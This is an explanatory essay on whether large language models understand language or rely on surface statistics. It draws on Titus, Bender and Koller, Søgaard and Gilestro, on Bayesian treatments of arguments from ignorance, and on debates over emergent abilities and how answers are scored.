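# Surface Statistics or Internal Concepts: How to Judge Whether a Language Model Understands

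## The question and the two rival explanations

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which piece of text is likely to come next. Such programs run chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which answer questions on almost any subject in fluent prose and are often right. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about what to conclude from this. Some think that when a model answers a question about dogs correctly, it does so because something inside it stands for dogs. Others think that the model has only learned which words tend to go with the word "dog", and that readers, who do know about dogs, supply the meaning. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "deeply divided" on whether such models understand linguistic content.

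The disagreement is partly about what happens inside the models, which experiments can address, and partly about what the word "understand" requires, which no experiment on a model will settle. People easily confuse the two questions, so it helps to start with the first.

### How a model predicts the next token

Before a model can process a text, software splits it into tokens, which may be whole words, punctuation marks or fragments with no meaning of their own. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer cuts into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model converts each number into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. An attention mechanism in each layer mixes information from earlier tokens into the vector for the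 current one. The vector for "bat" may start out with features of both the animal and the piece of sports equipment, but the animal features may disappear in later layers if "baseball" came earlier in the text. The model uses the last vector to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes a text. They change with each text, while the model's parameters, often many billions of them, stay the same once training is over.

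Suppose that the training material contains this passage: "Anna put the key in the red box. Then she moved it to the blue box. The key is now in the blue box." At the last "the", the model assigns some probability to each possible next token. The training software looks up the token that really followed, "blue", and computes a penalty, the loss:

loss = −log p(next token | all earlier tokens)

If the model gave "blue" a probability of 2 per cent, the loss (with natural logarithms) is about 3.9; at 50 per cent, it would be about 0.7. The software then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and repeats this across an enormous body of text. Afterwards, developers usually train the model further on instructions paired with good responses, on human raters' preferences, and on problems where the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

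The procedure rewards a high probability for "blue". It does not specify how the model should arrive at one.

### Three meanings of "only statistics"

The claim that a language model does "only statistics" can mean at least three things, and the passage about Anna shows how much they differ.

It can mean that the model replays memorised strings. If the passage, or something very close to it, occurred in the training text, the model could complete it much as a person completes a familiar line of verse. This does happen, but it cannot be the general explanation. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, points out that most models can memorise only a small fraction of their training text, and that they also do well on text that was not in it. His example is a line from Shakespeare's sonnets, "Look in thy mirror and tell the face thou", followed by a blank. Someone who remembers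 the sonnet fills in "viewest", but anyone else has to find a word some other way.

A second meaning is that the model relies on which words occur close together. In the passage about Anna, a rule that repeats the last colour mentioned gives "blue" without using any information about keys, boxes or moving. Rules of this sort can generate sentences that nobody has written before, so novelty alone is not evidence against this explanation. They can also work over long distances, because attention lets a model use regularities between words many pages apart. The usual term for all such regularities is surface statistics, meaning patterns in how words and phrases occur near or after one another, without reference to what they are about.

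"Statistics" can also mean any function from text to probabilities that a training procedure has fitted to data. Every language model does statistics in this sense. The definition also covers a function that keeps a record of where the key is, updates the record at the word "moved", and reads the colour off the record at the end. Training could in principle produce such a function, and it would predict "blue" very well. Neural networks are flexible enough for this because, as Keller and Eisenmann note, they can approximate any continuous function. So the observation that a model "just predicts the next token" is true, but it describes the model's task and doesn't settle which method the model uses.

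The same gap weakens an argument on the other side. Søgaard reasons that because models cannot memorise everything, they must guess, and that "such guessing requires semantics." Limited memory does prevent models from replaying all of their training text, but they could still guess with the colour-mentioned-last rule, which also compresses a large body of text into a small number of parameters.

### Titus's two hypotheses and the Functioning Criterion

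In *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, the philosopher Lisa Miracchi Titus (2024) frames this dispute as a choice between two explanations. The Semantic Hypothesis is the view that one can rightly attribute some form of semantic understanding, or the grounds for it, to models of this kind. The rival Statistical Hypothesis is that their meaningful-looking output "piggybacks on human capacities for meaningful language use but does not replicate it". People use words systematically to talk about things, so where words appear in text correlates strongly with what they mean. A program that is sensitive only to the placement of words will therefore produce text that looks as if meaning had guided it.

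To decide between the two explanations, Titus proposes a necessary condition for understanding, the Functioning Criterion. It must be possible to explain causally how the system works by appeal to the meanings of its internal states and the relations among those meanings, and this working must typically drive both how the states change and what the system outwardly does. She leaves open whether understanding also requires consciousness or a body. She accepts that a computer operates mechanically only on formal properties, ultimately ones and zeros. It can still meet the criterion if the best explanation of its behaviour mentions what its states are about, but not if an explanation in terms of word placement does just as well.

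The criterion rests on a distinction between carrying information and functioning to carry it. Word2Vec, a family of small models from 2013 that learned one vector per word by predicting neighbouring words, makes a clear case. Researchers found that they could solve analogies with its vectors by arithmetic:

vec(Switzerland) − vec(Swiss) = vec(Cambodia) − x

The word whose vector lies nearest to x tends to be "Cambodian". On a test of analogies about meaning, such as brother to sister as grandson to granddaughter, one version of the program got 55 per cent right and another 24 per cent. Some of the successes may be weak evidence, because "Cambodian" lies close to "Cambodia" anyway. The vectors thus carry information about countries and nationalities, in the sense that they correlate with them. This doesn't show that the program uses that information, just as a tree's rings carry information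 about its age that the tree doesn't use.

Titus concludes that the Statistical Hypothesis should be the default. Both sides accept the correlation between word placement and meaning, the hypothesis is the simpler explanation, and in her view behaviour alone cannot overturn it. The strength of her conclusion depends on her claim that a model trained on prediction most plausibly tracks properties like the probability of the next word, since prediction needs those. But the model has to compute that probability for each new text, and keeping track of the key is one way to do so. The training target therefore favours neither side. Titus says the most interesting reply to her argument is that models might become sensitive to meaning because this helps them predict, and she asks for causal evidence from inside the models. When she wrote, in 2023, she knew of no such analysis of GPT-3 or ChatGPT,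 and she said she had not shown that the models lack understanding. Researchers had by then begun this kind of work on much smaller systems, including Othello-GPT, which learned from lists of moves in a board game.

Her two positions concern whole systems, but for testing it is more useful to ask about one behaviour at a time. The statistical hypothesis is that sensitivity to surface statistics alone produces the behaviour. The concept hypothesis is that an internal representation of the thing the text is about produces it. An internal representation is a state inside the model that carries information about something and that the model uses because it carries that information. The second condition is adopted from Titus's distinction and excludes information that is merely present in the activations. Both hypotheses may be true of the same model, for different behaviours. The concept hypothesis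 is weaker than Titus's Semantic Hypothesis, since a model could keep track of Anna's key and still fall well short of understanding English.

### The octopus

Another, older argument starts from a definition of meaning. *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, defines meaning as a relation between linguistic expressions and the communicative intents that speakers use them to convey. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. Intents typically concern something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open. Understanding, on this definition, is a mapping from language to something that is not language.

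Their thought experiment has two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at spotting patterns, and in time it can predict how one islander will reply to the other. One day it cuts the cable and begins to answer in that islander's place. As *Agentic Large Language Models* retells the story, the deception works for small talk but fails when the other islander asks for help fending off a bear, because the octopus has no idea what a bear or a stick is. Bender (2026) concludes in a lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, that an intelligent learner given access only to form learns only patterns in form. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad had made a similar point in 1990, which he called the symbol-grounding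 problem, by describing someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese.

The bear is the weakest part of the story. The octopus fails because it has only overheard two people chatting, whereas a current model's training text includes a great deal of advice about bears, which a chatbot will pass on. Bender and Koller's argument survives this difference because it does not really depend on the octopus failing. Its premises are that meaning is a relation between form and something outside form, and that the learner receives only form. From these they infer that the learner cannot acquire the relation.

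The second premise has become less straightforward because many models now also process images and sound. Titus doubts that this helps much. A picture can share some features with what it shows, such as colour or right-angled corners, and to that extent a model that learns from pictures gets closer to the things themselves. But a dollar bill often appears as a trapezium in a photograph, and being a cat is not a property of any arrangement of pixels. She argues that the model still learns only how captions and pixels go together.

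### Five positions on reference

Most replies to the octopus argument concern the inference from those premises. Søgaard classifies them using a distinction between inferential semantics, the relations between expressions (buying a car implies buying a vehicle), and referential semantics, the relation between words and the things they are about. He sorts the literature by which of these each author attributes to models, and why. He finds five positions and adds his own.

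| Position | Inferential semantics | Referential semantics | What fixes reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All syntax | No | No | – |
| Inferential only | Yes | No | – |
| Mapping | Yes | Yes | Internal structure that resembles the structure of the world |
| Communicative chains | Yes | Yes | Causal links to human speakers |
| Chatbots only | Yes | Only after training on human feedback | Interaction with people |
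| Søgaard's own | Yes | Yes | Internal structure and causal links together |

Bender and Koller hold the all-syntax view, as did John Searle, whose 1980 Chinese Room argument describes a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols he cannot read. Søgaard thinks holders of this view would, if pressed, retreat to the inferential view, because models plainly do well at entailment, synonyms and analogies. Their disagreement with Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, who defended the inferential view in 2022, would then be mostly about whether to call such abilities semantic. Søgaard concedes that syntax and semantics are hard to separate in practice, because a model that has learned to tell verbs from nouns looks very much like one that has learned to tell processes from things.

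The mapping view goes further, and there is some evidence bearing on it. Models trained separately on different languages arrange their word vectors in such similar patterns that researchers have extracted bilingual dictionaries by aligning them, without using any translated word pairs. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if the models had learned only how expressions relate to one another. This does not follow, because speakers of German and English live in the same world and talk about much the same things. The word for "dog" therefore appears near similar words in both languages, and models that tracked only which words appear together could produce matching patterns. The result does show that text carries more information about how the world is structured than the image of the Chinese–Chinese dictionary would lead one to expect, but it does not show that a model uses that information.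 Søgaard claims only what he calls weak referential semantics, a link to some other representation of the world rather than to the world itself.

Defenders of communicative chains, among them Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, and Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, do not appeal to the model's internal structure at all. In Saul Kripke's well-known example, a man who knows only that Richard Feynman was a physicist still refers to Feynman when he uses the name, because it reached him through a chain of speakers that began with people who knew Feynman. A model trained on what people wrote about Feynman is at the end of the same sort of chain. Patrick Butlin, and Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, want more than inherited text and appeal to training on human feedback. Søgaard objects that a model might already be so good that the feedback changed none of its parameters. The models before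 and after feedback would then be identical, yet only the second would refer to things. He concludes that internal structure may fix the meaning of colour words, and chains of speakers the meaning of names.

Another reply, *Language Models Model Language* (2025), treats "grounded meaning" as a requirement of certain theories of language, not of language itself. Following the linguist Witold Mańczak, it identifies language with the totality of texts. On that view, the octopus had access to all there was to learn. People who agree with Titus that a representation meaning "dog" must bear some relation to dogs are unlikely to accept this.

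### Why internal structure does not settle reference

Suppose researchers find a state in a model's activations that tracks the key as it moves from the red box to the blue one, and show that the model's answer depends on this state. That would strongly support the concept hypothesis about this behaviour. It would not show that the model refers to a real key, because Anna and the key exist only in the text. The state tracks the situation that the text describes, and whether anything in the model connects with actual keys is a separate question.

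The same holds when the text is about real things. A state that records which of two boxes holds a key has the same structure as one that records which of two lights is on, so structure alone cannot determine what the state is about. A large web of concepts will fit fewer things than a two-way switch will, which is why Søgaard requires a world model to have broad coverage, but it can still fit more than one. Those who believe in communicative chains think reference depends on the history of the words, so two models with the same activations could refer to different things. They would accept that a model with very crude internals refers, provided its words came from the right source. Bender and Koller would deny this even of a model with very rich internals if it had no access to what speakers intend. The finding about the activations therefore need not change either camp's mind, though it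 would matter a great deal to anyone who had explained the model's answer by the colour-mentioned-last rule.

### "Stochastic parrots"

The best-known phrase in this debate, "stochastic parrot", bears on both questions. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" by their probabilities, "without any reference to meaning". Readers have since treated the phrase as a theory of what models can do, and have tried to refute it.

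Bender does not offer it as one. In an October 2024 interview, published in *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), she explained that the metaphor was meant to make vivid that these systems handle only the form of language. The paper drew on the image of the bird, but she now thinks the verb "to parrot", to repeat without understanding, is a better source for the metaphor. "Stochastic" means that the repetition is random, following a probability distribution, rather than verbatim. She called the claim that a model has no inner life "just a description". Eryk Salvaggio notes in *🎯🦜* (2026), a sentence-by-sentence reading of the original passage, that Bender and her co-author Margaret Mitchell both returned to the phrase in 2026.

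This description could still be wrong, and some of its claims could be true while others are false. The passage Salvaggio goes through begins with the claim that a model's text is not grounded in communicative intent, a model of the world, or a model of the reader's state of mind. Whether a program has communicative intent depends largely on what counts as intent, and a high test score will not settle that. But people can find out whether a program contains a model of the world, in the modest sense of a state that tracks Anna's key.

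*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) uses models' behaviour to test what it calls the strong version of the idea, that surface regularities explain everything a model does. The tests use made-up rules in the style of invented languages, where following the instruction means going against familiar word patterns. At least one model clearly followed each rule, and for most rules, most models did. These early results cover only part of the planned set, and the paper does not claim that models have human-like understanding. The results count against the statistical hypothesis as a full account of what models do, but they do not address Bender's point about intent. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) also argues for dropping the parrot metaphor for models that work through a problem in steps, partly because people who picture a parrot may see little need for regulation.

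## The appeal to ignorance, for and against understanding

People on both sides of this dispute sometimes appeal to ignorance, inferring that a claim is true because nobody has disproved it, or false because nobody has proved it. Some say that no one can show a model is only using statistics, so it must have concepts. Others say that no one has shown it has concepts, so it is only using statistics.

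Wagemans (2002), in *Conceptualizing fallacies*, illustrates the problem with a short medieval proof that God exists because nobody has proven that he does not. One could equally argue that God does not exist because nobody has proven that he does. The two arguments have the same form, and their premises can both be true, but their conclusions contradict each other, so the form is invalid. The same goes for the two arguments about language models.

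Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, whose theory of argument Wagemans discusses, add that people who commit this fallacy overlook the neutral position and assume that a discussion has to end with a yes or a no. If one side's argument fails, the question may still be open. Yet rejecting every inference from missing evidence would be too strict, because scientists and historians routinely rely on such inferences.

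### When absence of evidence counts

The philosopher Douglas Walton thought many arguments from ignorance were reasonable. In *Burden of Proof*, Walton (1988) imagines a thorough FBI investigation that finds no evidence that a man called Bob is a Soviet spy. The investigators may tentatively conclude that he isn't one. In *Presumption, Burden of Proof and Lack of Evidence*, Walton (2008) describes historians who have searched tombstones, accounts of military campaigns and other sources and found no Roman soldier decorated after his death. They conclude that the Romans did not give posthumous decorations, but would change their minds if they found a case.

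Both arguments depend on a further premise, that if the claim were true, the search would have found evidence of it. Wagemans points out that adding this premise makes the argument logically valid. The remaining question is whether the premise is true. A tombstone is a likely place to record a decoration, so the Roman argument is fairly strong. A competent spy hides the evidence, so the argument about Bob is weaker, however hard the FBI looked. In the McCarthy hearings, accusers treated some people as Communists because nothing in the files disproved it. The premise fails badly there, because files would rarely contain such disproof even for people who were not Communists.

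Walton also considers it a reasonable argument from ignorance to assume that a gun is loaded if you don't know whether it is. Hinton (2018), in *On Arguments from Ignorance*, objects that this confuses what is prudent to do with what is reasonable to believe. We infer only that the gun might be loaded, and act accordingly. Similarly, a hospital might sensibly refuse to rely on a chatbot's grasp of drug doses until somebody has tested it, but that refusal would not be evidence about what the chatbot represents.

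### The probability of a concept after a failed search

We can rarely be certain that a search would have found its target if the target were there, so the psychologists Mike Oaksford and Ulrike Hahn treat the argument from ignorance in terms of probability. In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, Oaksford and Hahn (2004) conclude that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. In *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) set out the calculation for a drug toxicity test, and the same calculation applies to a search for a concept in a language model.

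Let C be the claim that a particular internal representation produces a particular behaviour. Three numbers matter:

- h, the probability of C before the search (the prior)
- n, the probability that the search finds the representation if C is true (the sensitivity)
- f, the probability that the search seems to find it although C is false (the false-positive rate)

A search can come up empty in two ways. C may be true and the search may miss it, which has probability h(1 − n). Or C may be false and the search may correctly find nothing, which has probability (1 − h)(1 − f). Bayes' theorem tells us to divide the probability of a miss by the total probability of an empty search:

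P(C | nothing found) = h(1 − n) / [h(1 − n) + (1 − h)(1 − f)]

Hahn and colleagues calculate the probability that the claim is false, which is one minus this figure.

Suppose that 100 of 200 models have the representation (h = 0.5) and that the false-positive rate is 0.05. A search with a sensitivity of 0.9 finds nothing in 10 of the models that have the representation and in 95 of those that don't. If the search finds nothing in a model, the probability that the model has the representation is therefore 10 in 105, or about 10 per cent. A search with a sensitivity of 0.2 finds nothing in 80 of the models that have it and again in 95 of those that don't, so the probability is 80 in 175, or about 46 per cent. Researchers can truthfully report finding nothing in both cases, but only the more sensitive search gives much reason to think that the representation is absent.

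The prior matters too, as do searches that succeed. With the same false-positive rate of 0.05, the probability of C after each kind of result is:

| Prior | Nothing found, sensitivity 0.2 | Nothing found, sensitivity 0.9 | Something found, sensitivity 0.2 | Something found, sensitivity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 17% | 3% | 50% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 10% | 80% | 95% |
| 0.8 | 77% | 30% | 94% | 99% |

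An insensitive search is therefore almost worthless when it fails but quite informative when it succeeds, provided that false positives are rare.

Repeating a poor search helps only if the searches are independent. With a prior of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 0.2, about thirteen independent failures would bring the probability down to 10 per cent. But thirteen searches that use the same method are not independent, because if the model stores the information in a form that the method cannot detect, all thirteen will miss it.

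These numbers are made up. Researchers could estimate a method's real sensitivity by trying it on systems known to contain the representation, such as small ones built for the purpose. The method might still not work equally well on a large language model. Even so, a report of a failed search that doesn't discuss the method's sensitivity leaves out the figure readers most need.

### Arguing from the lack of a disproof

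The argument in favour of concepts takes an extra step, from a missing disproof to a positive conclusion, like the claim that ghosts exist because nobody has shown that they don't. Hahn and colleagues consider whether this step makes the argument a fallacy, and decide that it doesn't. In their example, the organiser of a staff picnic says that Smith hasn't said he's *not* coming. You learn nothing from this if nobody has replied to the invitation yet, but if everyone has replied, Smith is coming. The strength of the inference depends on how complete the replies are, which the psychologists call epistemic closure.

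They tested the idea on 72 undergraduates, who rated arguments about a library catalogue, a train timetable, hospital notes and a newspaper archive on a scale from 0 to 10. Arguments with the twist averaged 3.36 overall, but for the library catalogue they scored 6.16, against 4.0 for the ordinary argument from missing evidence to a negative conclusion. Presumably students thought a catalogue more likely to show that a book is out than that it is on the shelf. The ratings don't prove that people judge such arguments well, but they fit the idea that an argument's strength depends on its content rather than its form. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, extend this view to other traditional fallacies, such as begging the question.

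To show that a language model's behaviour is due to surface statistics alone, somebody would have to state the patterns involved and show that they account for the behaviour. That may be feasible for a three-sentence story about a key in a box. For a chatbot that converses about almost anything, nobody could write out all the patterns, even if the model used nothing else. We should therefore expect to lack such a demonstration whether or not the model has concepts, so the lack of one is very weak evidence that the model has them.

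### Who has the burden of proof

At this point one side often says that the other has the burden of proof. Walton describes this burden as an allocation that sets how strong an argument each side needs to persuade the other. In one of his examples, a customer claims compensation for a dress she says she left at a dry cleaner's. She has lost the receipt, and the cleaner's books contain no record of the dress. The judge rules for the cleaner because the customer has to prove she delivered the dress. Walton finds this reasonable, and he thinks it would be fallacious for the customer to argue that she must have delivered the dress because the cleaner can't prove otherwise.

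The ruling decides who pays without establishing what happened to the dress. Walton similarly distinguishes presumption from evidence. A court may declare a man dead years after he disappeared from home, although he could easily be alive. But if a hiker disappears in mountains where no lost person has ever survived a week, the lack of any sign of life is arguably evidence of death. Courts need presumptions because they have to reach a decision. Researchers who study language models can usually leave a question open, which is one reason to be careful about borrowing the idea from law. *Burdens of persuasion and proof in everyday argumentation* (2010) reports that Hahn and Oaksford trace its transfer out of law to the nineteenth-century writer Richard Whately and have doubts about it.

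The phrase "burden of proof" is ambiguous. *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* (Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster, 2012) separates the duty to have enough evidence for a belief from the duty to offer arguments for it in a discussion. Anyone who asserts that a model has a concept of dogs, or that it has only statistics, owes the others an argument. If one side offers none, the other still needs evidence for its own belief.

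Titus puts the burden of proof on those who attribute understanding to the models, and she gives two reasons besides simplicity. First, people readily see minds where there are none. Even Eliza, a simple chatbot from 1966, drew strong reactions from its users. Second, when we infer understanding from the behaviour of other people and animals, we can also appeal to shared biology and evolution, which we can't do with a language model. Both are reasons to think that an impressive conversation has a high false-positive rate as a test for understanding. They weaken one kind of evidence for concepts but don't provide evidence against them. The lack of causal findings about GPT-3 was weak evidence against concepts, since she knew of no search for such findings.

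Titus also describes the causal evidence she wants. Researchers would have to propose a causal account in which a model's states have meanings, find those states, and change them to see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. The account would also have to explain the results better than one based on word statistics. A group led by Atticus Geiger ran a similar test in 2021 on BERT, an earlier language model, but it did not convince Titus. The group had trained its version of BERT on hand-labelled sentences to make it detect certain semantic structures, so the result was weak evidence of what a model learns from prediction alone.

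### Gilestro's mimicry trap

Giorgio Gilestro, a neurobiologist who studies insects, thinks in *The Mimicry Trap* (2026) that the default has shifted. He writes about intelligence, which he defines as the capacity to achieve goals flexibly in many environments, and leaves open whether models have understanding in a richer sense. People fall into the mimicry trap when they decide in advance that something cannot have a certain ability, see it do what would count as evidence of that ability in anyone else, and reclassify the evidence as imitation to preserve their view.

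Gilestro's historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston who wrote accomplished neoclassical verse. In 1772 a committee of eighteen prominent citizens examined her before attesting that she had written her poems. Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had "produced a Phillis Wheatley; but it could not produce a poet". His verdict did not depend on the poems, so no poem could have changed it. Gilestro says that the comparison concerns only the structure of this mistake, not the wrongs done to her.

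Gilestro offers seven questions for recognising the trap. He addresses them to sceptics, and the last column adapts them for people who believe a model has concepts.

| Test | Question for the sceptic | Question for the believer |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifiability | What evidence would change your mind? | What failure would change your mind? |
| Invisible absence | Are you saying that something unobservable is missing? | Are you saying that something unobservable is present? |
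| Ontological precedence | Does your conclusion follow from what the system is, whatever it does? | Does your conclusion follow from the system's size or its likeness to a brain, whatever it does? |
| Consistency | Would you apply this standard to humans? | Would you credit a much simpler program on the same evidence? |
| Goal-post | Did you change the criteria after a model met them? | Did you change the criteria after a model failed them? |
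| Mechanism | Do you object to how the model works rather than to what it does? | Do you ignore how the model works? |
| Contamination | Do you dismiss a success because the model learned from data? | Did you check whether the answers were in the training data? |

Gilestro argues that failing the falsifiability, invisible absence or ontological precedence test is enough to show that someone is in the trap. He treats failures on the other four tests as symptoms, because a single complaint of that kind may well be correct. For instance, a model may really have seen the test questions in training.

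He condenses the tests into a challenge to the sceptic. If models keep improving until they match or exceed human experts on new problems, and researchers find ever more sophisticated representations inside them, at what point would the sceptic concede that this is no longer mimicry? The sceptic must answer before the results come in, by describing a test that someone could run and that would also count as evidence of understanding in humans and animals. Titus nearly meets these conditions, but she would need to say how to decide which of two causal accounts better explains the results.

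Gilestro thinks that the philosopher Luciano Floridi does not meet them. In Gilestro's reconstruction, Floridi argues that intelligence requires processing meanings and that language models process only the formal structure of text, so they are not intelligent. The argument is valid, but its second premise already assumes most of the conclusion. Unless Floridi says what would show that a model *does* process meanings, no result can bear on the question. Gilestro also puts the point in Bayesian terms. If the missing ingredient makes no difference to what anyone could observe, every result is equally probable with or without it. A test for the ingredient would then have a sensitivity equal to its false-positive rate, so no result would change the prior probability that the ingredient is present.

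This is a good objection to a claim about how models work, but it has less force against a definition. Bender and Koller define understanding in terms of speakers' intents. One can reject that definition as a poor account of what people mean by the word, but not as a failed prediction. Gilestro partly allows for this by treating the views that meaning requires a body, or participation in social practices, as legitimate positions outside the scope of his argument.

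A sceptic can also fail his challenge and be right. If she cannot say what would change her mind, her confidence doesn't depend on the evidence, but this gives us no information about the model. To conclude from her failure that the model must have concepts would be close to what John Locke meant by *argumentum ad ignorantiam*, a term he introduced in 1690. As Hinton explains, Locke was describing a debating tactic in which one person requires the other to accept an alleged proof or produce a better one.

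Gilestro does not go that far, but he argues that blanket denial now needs evidence of its own. He cites positive findings, such as a record of the board inside Othello-GPT. He also says that inspection of the models has not revealed the lookup tables that sceptics would have expected, which is another argument from missing evidence. It works against one giant table, which would be too large to fit in the model. But many overlapping rules about word patterns would be much harder to recognise, and Gilestro does not say how likely researchers would be to find them.

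### The same demand on believers

Gilestro suggests that the useful question now is which failures should lower our estimate of a model's intelligence, but he doesn't list any. People who attribute concepts to models need such a list as much as sceptics need a list of successes that would change their minds. If someone credits every right answer to a concept and blames every wrong one on a badly worded prompt, no evidence can count against their claim, just as none could count against Jefferson's verdict.

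An excuse for a model's failure can be legitimate if it has a consequence that anyone can check. Early chatbots often said that "strawberry" contains two r's, and Gilestro attributes this at least partly to tokens, which hide the individual letters from the model. If so, the mistake should become rarer when the letters are typed separately. An excuse with no testable consequence lets people keep believing that the model understands, but it doesn't explain the failure.

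A believer could meet Gilestro's three conditions by saying, for example, "I think the model keeps track of where objects are. If its answers follow the last colour mentioned, even when that colour has nothing to do with the object, I'll withdraw the claim for stories of this type." Undecided people can do the same. Gilestro accepts agnosticism about a specific question from people who say what would change their minds, but not from people who would stay undecided whatever happened.

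### What a testable claim specifies

"Language models understand" and "language models only use statistics" are both too vague for anyone to make such a commitment. A claim that researchers can test specifies a concept, a model, a behaviour and a rival explanation. For example:

*When this model, without tools, completes short stories in which someone moves an object from one coloured box to another, it uses an internal record of which box the object is in, and does not simply repeat the last colour mentioned.*

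The concept here is an object's location, which is narrow enough for researchers to say what a record of it would have to contain. They would have to define "the concept of a dog" more precisely, since it could involve barking, being a mammal or looking like a dog, and a model might represent some of these and not others.

Naming the model is complicated because, as Gilestro notes, "LLM" can refer to a model fresh from its first training on text, a chat model, a system with tools, a combination of people and software, or a finished product. If a system with tools writes down where the key is and reads the note later, it may answer correctly even though the model inside it keeps no record of the location. It would then be unsurprising if a search of the model's activations found no such record.

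The claim should extend only as far as the observed behaviour. Success with stories about two boxes does not show that the model would succeed with twenty, or that it uses the same method when it gives directions in a city.

The rival explanation is the part people most often leave out. "It's only statistics" is not a rival explanation until someone says which statistics, because the vague version fits any result. The last-colour rule is specific enough to test. If the story about Anna's key includes the sentence "The green box stayed empty" just before the end, the rule gives "green", while a record of the key's location gives "blue". An answer of "blue" would count against that rule but not against every other rule. A program that repeats whatever colour follows "moved it to the" would also output "blue", and ruling that out would take a different story.

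## What emergence and opacity can establish

People who attribute concepts to language models seldom rely on a bare appeal to ignorance. More often, ignorance is one premise in a longer argument:

1. Nobody programmed the ability into the model.
2. The ability appeared once models were large enough, and nobody had predicted it.
3. Nobody can say how the model does it.
4. So the model must have formed concepts.

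The first three statements are true of some abilities, but they support the conclusion only if they are less likely to be true of a model that relies on surface statistics.

### "Nobody programmed it"

Researchers don't know how to choose good values for a model's parameters in advance. As Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) explains, they start with random values and let training adjust them. So no engineer wrote a procedure for tracking Anna's key from the red box to the blue one, or a rule for repeating the last colour mentioned. If a model uses either one, it acquired it in training.

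People sometimes call an ability "emergent" to mean that the training text did not contain the task. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) says only that developers did not explicitly include the tasks it discusses. In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems, point out that outsiders typically don't know what a model learned from, so it is hard to tell a general ability from memorised examples or shortcuts. They suggest that extensive training on text may have implicitly "programmed" the models.

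Models also get some of their help from the prompt. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci describe experiments by Sheng Lu and colleagues on 22 tasks. On all but two, the models did barely better than guessing unless the prompt included worked examples. Lu's group concluded that the abilities came from in-context learning, the use of examples in the prompt, and were not truly emergent. Models have improved so much since then that the scores are of historical interest. The conclusion doesn't help to decide whether models use concepts or surface statistics, because a model could work out a rule from the examples or imitate their wording.

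### Sudden jumps and the scoring rule

Wei and colleagues gave the field its usual definition of an "emergent ability", which is one that larger models have, that smaller ones lack, and that nobody could have predicted by extending the trend from the smaller ones. Three-digit addition became a standard example. Berti and colleagues report that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1 per cent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, but some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

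One of the cases gives sceptics a reason for caution, because it shows that a failure that looks like a limit of the whole approach may only be a limit of the models tested so far. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without any of the major changes they had suggested.

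In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model has to produce L tokens and gets credit only if all of them are right. If it gets each token right with probability p, and mistakes are independent of one another, then:

probability of a fully correct answer = p^L

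For a ten-token answer, this gives:

| Probability that each token is right | Average number of correct tokens | Probability that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

Between the second row and the last, the model gains fewer than two correct tokens per answer, but its score rises from 11 to 90 per cent. The model in the first row gets half its tokens right and would give a fully correct answer about once in a thousand attempts, so it would probably score zero on a test of a hundred questions. Researchers might then conclude that it had no ability.

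Mistakes are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but their predictions held up well when they tested the GPT-3 family on arithmetic. The improvement looked smooth when nearly correct answers earned partial credit. With many more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. Finally, they deliberately made image-processing networks that improved smoothly seem to acquire an ability suddenly, by counting a reconstructed picture as a success only if its error fell below a cutoff.

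Partial credit can be misleading too. Berti and colleagues give the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724. An answer of 2724 is wrong by 7,000 but differs by only one token under the scoring rule that Schaeffer and colleagues used. Someone who needs the sum may reasonably care only about exact answers. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported emergent abilities were artefacts of the analysis, not that language models cannot have such abilities.

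### Jumps that remain

Some jumps in performance still appear when the scoring rule is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured performance on MMLU by the probability models gave the correct option, which can rise gradually even while the chosen answer stays wrong. Performance still began to rise sharply once training loss fell below a certain level.

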